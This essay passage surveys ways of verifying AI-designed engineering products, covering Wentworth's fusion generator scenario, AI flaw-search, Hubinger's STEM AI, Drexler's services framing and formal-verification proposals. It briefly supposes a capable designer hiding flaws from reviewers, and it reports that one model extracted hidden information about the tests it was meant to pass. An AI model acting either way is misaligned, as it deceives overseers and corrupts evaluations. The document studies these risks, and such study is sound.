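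He gives no measurements and says the idea would take a lot of work to test, because someone would have to study many products closely. A commenter reported the opposite experience, that reading about popular products mostly revealed good features they hadn't known about. The commenter also pointed out that almost anything can be improved with enough effort, so the question is how much effort it takes. At this level of generality, the evidence on both sides is a few people's impressions.

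Wentworth's other examples are more useful for reviewers of designs. In one, 100 workers each make a part of an expensive product that the company can launch only once, and a single bad part ruins it. If each part is right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the product works with a probability of

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent

If it fails, that alone doesn't show who made the bad part. In another, he pays a contractor to write part of an app. He could in principle prove that the code does what he wants, but stating what he wants precisely enough for a proof would take at least as much work as writing the code. OpenAI's processor experiment had a similar problem, since the models may have gained speed by leaving out features that the written requirements didn't mention.

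### A generator that works

Wentworth described a more dangerous form of the problem in *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020). Someone asks a future language model to design a cheap fusion generator that a person could build in a garage. The design works as promised, and the user shares the plans online without thinking to ask whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb. It could, and the model would have told them if they had asked. Other people eventually work this out, and by then nobody can withdraw the plans.

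The model's output in this story contains no lies or mistakes, and the generator would pass every test of its power output. Review fails because nobody knows to check for the danger. Safety margins don't help, and neither does monitoring, since the first sign of trouble may be a bomb.

One commenter thought the point was trivial, since nothing is completely safe. Wentworth answered with a story about an aeroplane whose levers for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and side by side. Pilots kept retracting the gear by mistake while landing, until someone attached a small rubber wheel to one lever. He concluded that designers should remove a hazard once, instead of relying on every user to avoid it every time. The commenter replied that accident rates have probably fallen for centuries as people have learned to handle dangerous technology, and could keep falling.

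Some arithmetic supports Wentworth. Suppose that a person forgets the crucial question one time in 1,000. If a designer has to remember it once, the chance of a miss is 0.1 per cent. If 10,000 users each have to remember it, the chance that at least one forgets is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995 per cent

The scenario is less convincing as a picture of careful review. The user could have asked a general question, such as what dangers the design creates, and the model would presumably have mentioned the bomb. Another commenter suggested building the system to withhold a design until it was confident that the user understood the consequences. Both ideas require an AI that knows what people would regard as a danger. A third commenter argued that the story is really about misuse, so the remedy would be to control access to such a model. That would limit the spread of the plans, but whoever controlled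 access would still need to know which plans were dangerous.

### Claims that have a certificate

Christiano and Wentworth are partly talking about different kinds of claim. The claim that a generator produces ten kilowatts can have a short certificate, since anyone can connect a meter. The claim that it will never do serious harm covers every circumstance in which someone might use, damage or modify it. If d is the design, the two claims have these forms:

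Works: there is some evidence c that passes a quick check and shows that d does its job
Safe: for every circumstance s, d does no serious harm in s

A single harmful circumstance refutes the second claim, which may remain unproven no matter how many harmless ones are found. Most of Christiano's examples concern whether something works, or whether a fault that somebody has pointed out is real. For instance, someone who claims that a program has a security hole can prove it by breaking in. Wentworth is concerned about faults that nobody has pointed out.

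Some claims about every circumstance do have a short certificate, because people can describe the circumstances exactly. Suppose that a force of up to R pulls on one point of a bracket, in any direction. If the bracket's stress is proportional to the load, an engineer can simulate a force of one kilonewton along each of three perpendicular axes. Call the resulting values of one stress component at some place in the bracket s₁, s₂ and s₃. The stress from any other direction is a weighted sum of these three, and its largest possible value is

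R√(s₁² + s₂² + s₃²)

If the values are 2, 3 and 6 megapascals and R is 10 kilonewtons, the stress there can't exceed 70 megapascals. The same three simulations also give the stress everywhere else in the bracket, so they cover infinitely many directions. They don't cover a force on a different part of the bracket, or heat, because the description left those out.

Real requirements vary in how far a certificate can go:

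| Requirement | What could settle it | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A new circuit matches a trusted one | A proof that covers every input | Whether the trusted circuit is right |
| An antenna has enough gain at the listed angles | A measurement at each angle | Conditions unlike those of the test |
| A bracket carries the listed loads | A simulation and a load test | Loads that nobody listed |
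| A drug improves average lung capacity | A randomized trial | Patients unlike those in the trial |
| A drug never causes a serious side effect | Nothing short | Rare or delayed effects |
| A chip layout is the best possible | Nothing short | Layouts that nobody has tried |
| Nobody can easily turn a generator into a weapon | Nothing short | Ideas that nobody has had yet |

People usually replace the requirements near the bottom with weaker ones. Drug companies can't show that a side effect never happens, but they can use the 3/n rule to put an upper bound on how often it does. The rule doesn't work for the weapon, because nobody can randomly sample the ideas people will have in the future.

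Christiano's alternative is to have AI systems search for flaws and have people confirm the ones found. This helps because a flaw is often easy to demonstrate once it has been found. A search that finds nothing is only as informative as it was thorough. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 designs have a serious flaw and that the search finds 90 per cent of them. Then 5 flawed designs pass along with 950 sound ones, so about 0.5 per cent of the accepted designs are flawed. Researchers could estimate the search's detection rate by planting flaws, but they can plant only the kinds they have already thought of. Adding more AI checkers helps less than it seems to, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

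### Limiting what the designer knows

A topology optimizer only optimizes a score, so any flaw in a bracket it designs is accidental. A more capable system with its own aims might hide a flaw from reviewers, and a design that passed review would then be less trustworthy than its review record suggested.

One response, which Evan Hubinger describes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), is to train a "STEM AI" only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Developers would use transparency tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to make sure that it wasn't modelling anything else. Because the system wouldn't model human behaviour, it should be much less able to trick people. Hubinger thinks it could still be very valuable, for example in work on protein folding or nanotechnology.

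He also lists several weaknesses. A model that considers only its own subjects might still create another model that considers more. Restricting it to technical problems limits its uses. It also can't help researchers align other AI systems, because its safety depends on not thinking about people. Developers might therefore end up with technology that makes advanced AI easier to build without making it safer.

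An AI that knows physics but nothing about people could design the fusion generator, but it would have no reason to think of bombs as a danger. Its ignorance would protect reviewers from manipulation, but it could not warn them about such dangers. It might also explain its designs poorly, since a good explanation depends on what the reader already knows.

Hubinger discusses a related proposal, "microscope AI", that relies more on human understanding. Developers would train a model to make predictions, use transparency tools to study what it had learned, and then make the decisions themselves. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts did something like this on a small scale. Hubinger says it is an open question whether a model can predict without also optimizing. A model that can identify the best action must in some way be searching for it.

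Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) questions the usual picture of advanced AI as a single agent that pursues goals, and proposes thinking of it as a collection of services instead. According to the *Summary of Eric Drexler’s work on reframing AI safety*, people would keep making the high-level decisions. The summary finds merit in Drexler's ideas but argues that people should be much more uncertain about AI than his writing implies.

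In a report published by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler also proposes separating a system's ability to learn from its knowledge of particular fields. Developers would limit what a problem-solving system could do by controlling the specialized knowledge it received and kept. His main example is a system that designs engineered products in conversation with people. His later *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* describes "open agencies", arrangements of AI systems that people can understand by looking at their structure, their relationships and how people developed them.

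Dividing the work could solve part of the problem with STEM AI. One system that knows only physics could design the generator, and another that knows a great deal about people could look for dangers. Reviewers would also have intermediate results to examine. But the division creates more places for mistakes, and in Wentworth's example of 100 workers, small error rates add up quickly because every part has to be right. Someone also has to tell the danger-finding system what counts as a danger, or trust it to know.

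### Proofs about a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending proof beyond circuits. In this approach, a *world model* describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a complete proof of safety.

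The world model needs to cover only the effects that matter for the specification, and where possible it should include more cases than can really happen. The bracket calculation worked this way. An engineer who doesn't know the direction of the force can allow for every direction, so the result holds for whichever one occurs.

The guarantee is only as good as the model. Let p be the proven limit on the chance of harm if the model is right, and q the chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters. Harm has to happen either while the model is right or while it is wrong, so

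P(harm) ≤ p + q

If p is one in a billion and q is 1 per cent, the limit on the probability of harm is about 1 per cent, and making the proof ten times stricter would barely change it. A wrong model doesn't necessarily lead to harm, so the true probability may be much lower, but the proof can't show this.

Andrew Dickson (2024) makes this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody can prove that the symbols match the world. His best example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. NASA's engineers used a formal verification tool to rule out failures caused by bugs in the onboard software. The proof didn't cover the landing itself, or even a defective transistor in the rover's computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and in one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts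 for about 20 per cent of the risk. Perfect software would therefore only reduce a failure rate of 50 per cent to about 40 per cent.

Dickson also argues that the most important models are out of reach. To prove that a machine can't make anything harmful to people, he says, researchers would need to simulate a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a deliberately simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a body would also require accurate starting data. When scientists at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, the data filled 1,400 terabytes, so mapping a whole brain in the same detail would take about 1.4 billion terabytes.

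Even with a perfect model, people would have to confirm that the physical machine matched the one in the proof, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. Inspectors have the same problem with a hollow printed bracket, whose inner surfaces they can't see. Dickson expects AI to help more with writing proofs than with building models, which he considers harder.

A commenter on Dickson's essay replied that he had attacked a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues make. Their examples include a machine that provably can't make certain listed pathogens and one that nobody can log into without the right credentials. They don't propose simulating a whole body. The correction is fair and brings the proposal closer to the checkable requirements in the table. But a proof about a list doesn't cover what is missing from the list, which is also the problem with the fusion generator.

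Another reply, posted under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that engineers don't have to verify every possible system, because they can design systems to be verifiable. Christiano made the same point about programs that may never stop. The reply adds that physicists already have a complete set of laws for everyday matter. Knowing the laws helps when computers can solve the equations, as they do with Maxwell's equations in antenna design. A living cell obeys the same laws, but knowing them helps much less because the calculation is far too large.

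Zac Hatfield-Dodds, of the AI company Anthropic, says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the approach shifts the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model is accurate enough. He would prefer researchers to use the time to work out directly what could go wrong. But building a world model requires that thinking too, and it produces a written list of assumptions that others can challenge. Engineers can also keep checking those assumptions while a system is in use, and shut it down if one fails.

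*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) proves that, under strict definitions, no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI, even without a physical world. A system is safe if it never makes a false claim, trusted if people assume it is safe, and an AGI if it always matches or exceeds human ability. A safe and trusted system will be unable to solve some problems that a person can easily and provably solve. The proof covers tasks such as program verification and planning. The paper notes that practical systems may use looser definitions, and a design checker that sometimes declines to answer can still be very useful.

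### Where the proposals stand in 2026

The design systems that companies use in 2026 restrict the task far more than they restrict what the AI knows. AlphaEvolve and the models that rewrote parts of OpenAI's Jalapeño chip are built on language models, which learn from large amounts of human writing, so they are close to the opposite of a STEM AI. They are safer to use on circuits mainly because a rewritten block has to match the original. A broadly capable model can still go outside a narrow task. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden information about the tests it was supposed to pass.

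Chip design resembles Drexler's division of labour more closely. A model proposes a change, separate tools check it, and engineers decide what to manufacture. Chip design is a weak test of his proposal, because chip companies had divided the work among separate tools before language models arrived. They also had exact descriptions of what each block should do, which a company designing a new drug or generator wouldn't have.

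Proofs, too, have advanced furthest in circuits, where the world model consists of ones and zeros. For structural parts, the certificate in Yang and Wang's 2026 system covers only the solver's accuracy and the limits on material. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) reports that world models have become a central theme in AI research, where the term means an internal representation that helps an AI system interpret its surroundings and anticipate change. A safety proof needs a stricter kind of model, one whose possible errors people can limit in advance. A learned model that correctly predicted the behaviour of 99 brackets out of 100 would be very useful to an engineer, but it couldn't support a guarantee of at most one failure in a billion.
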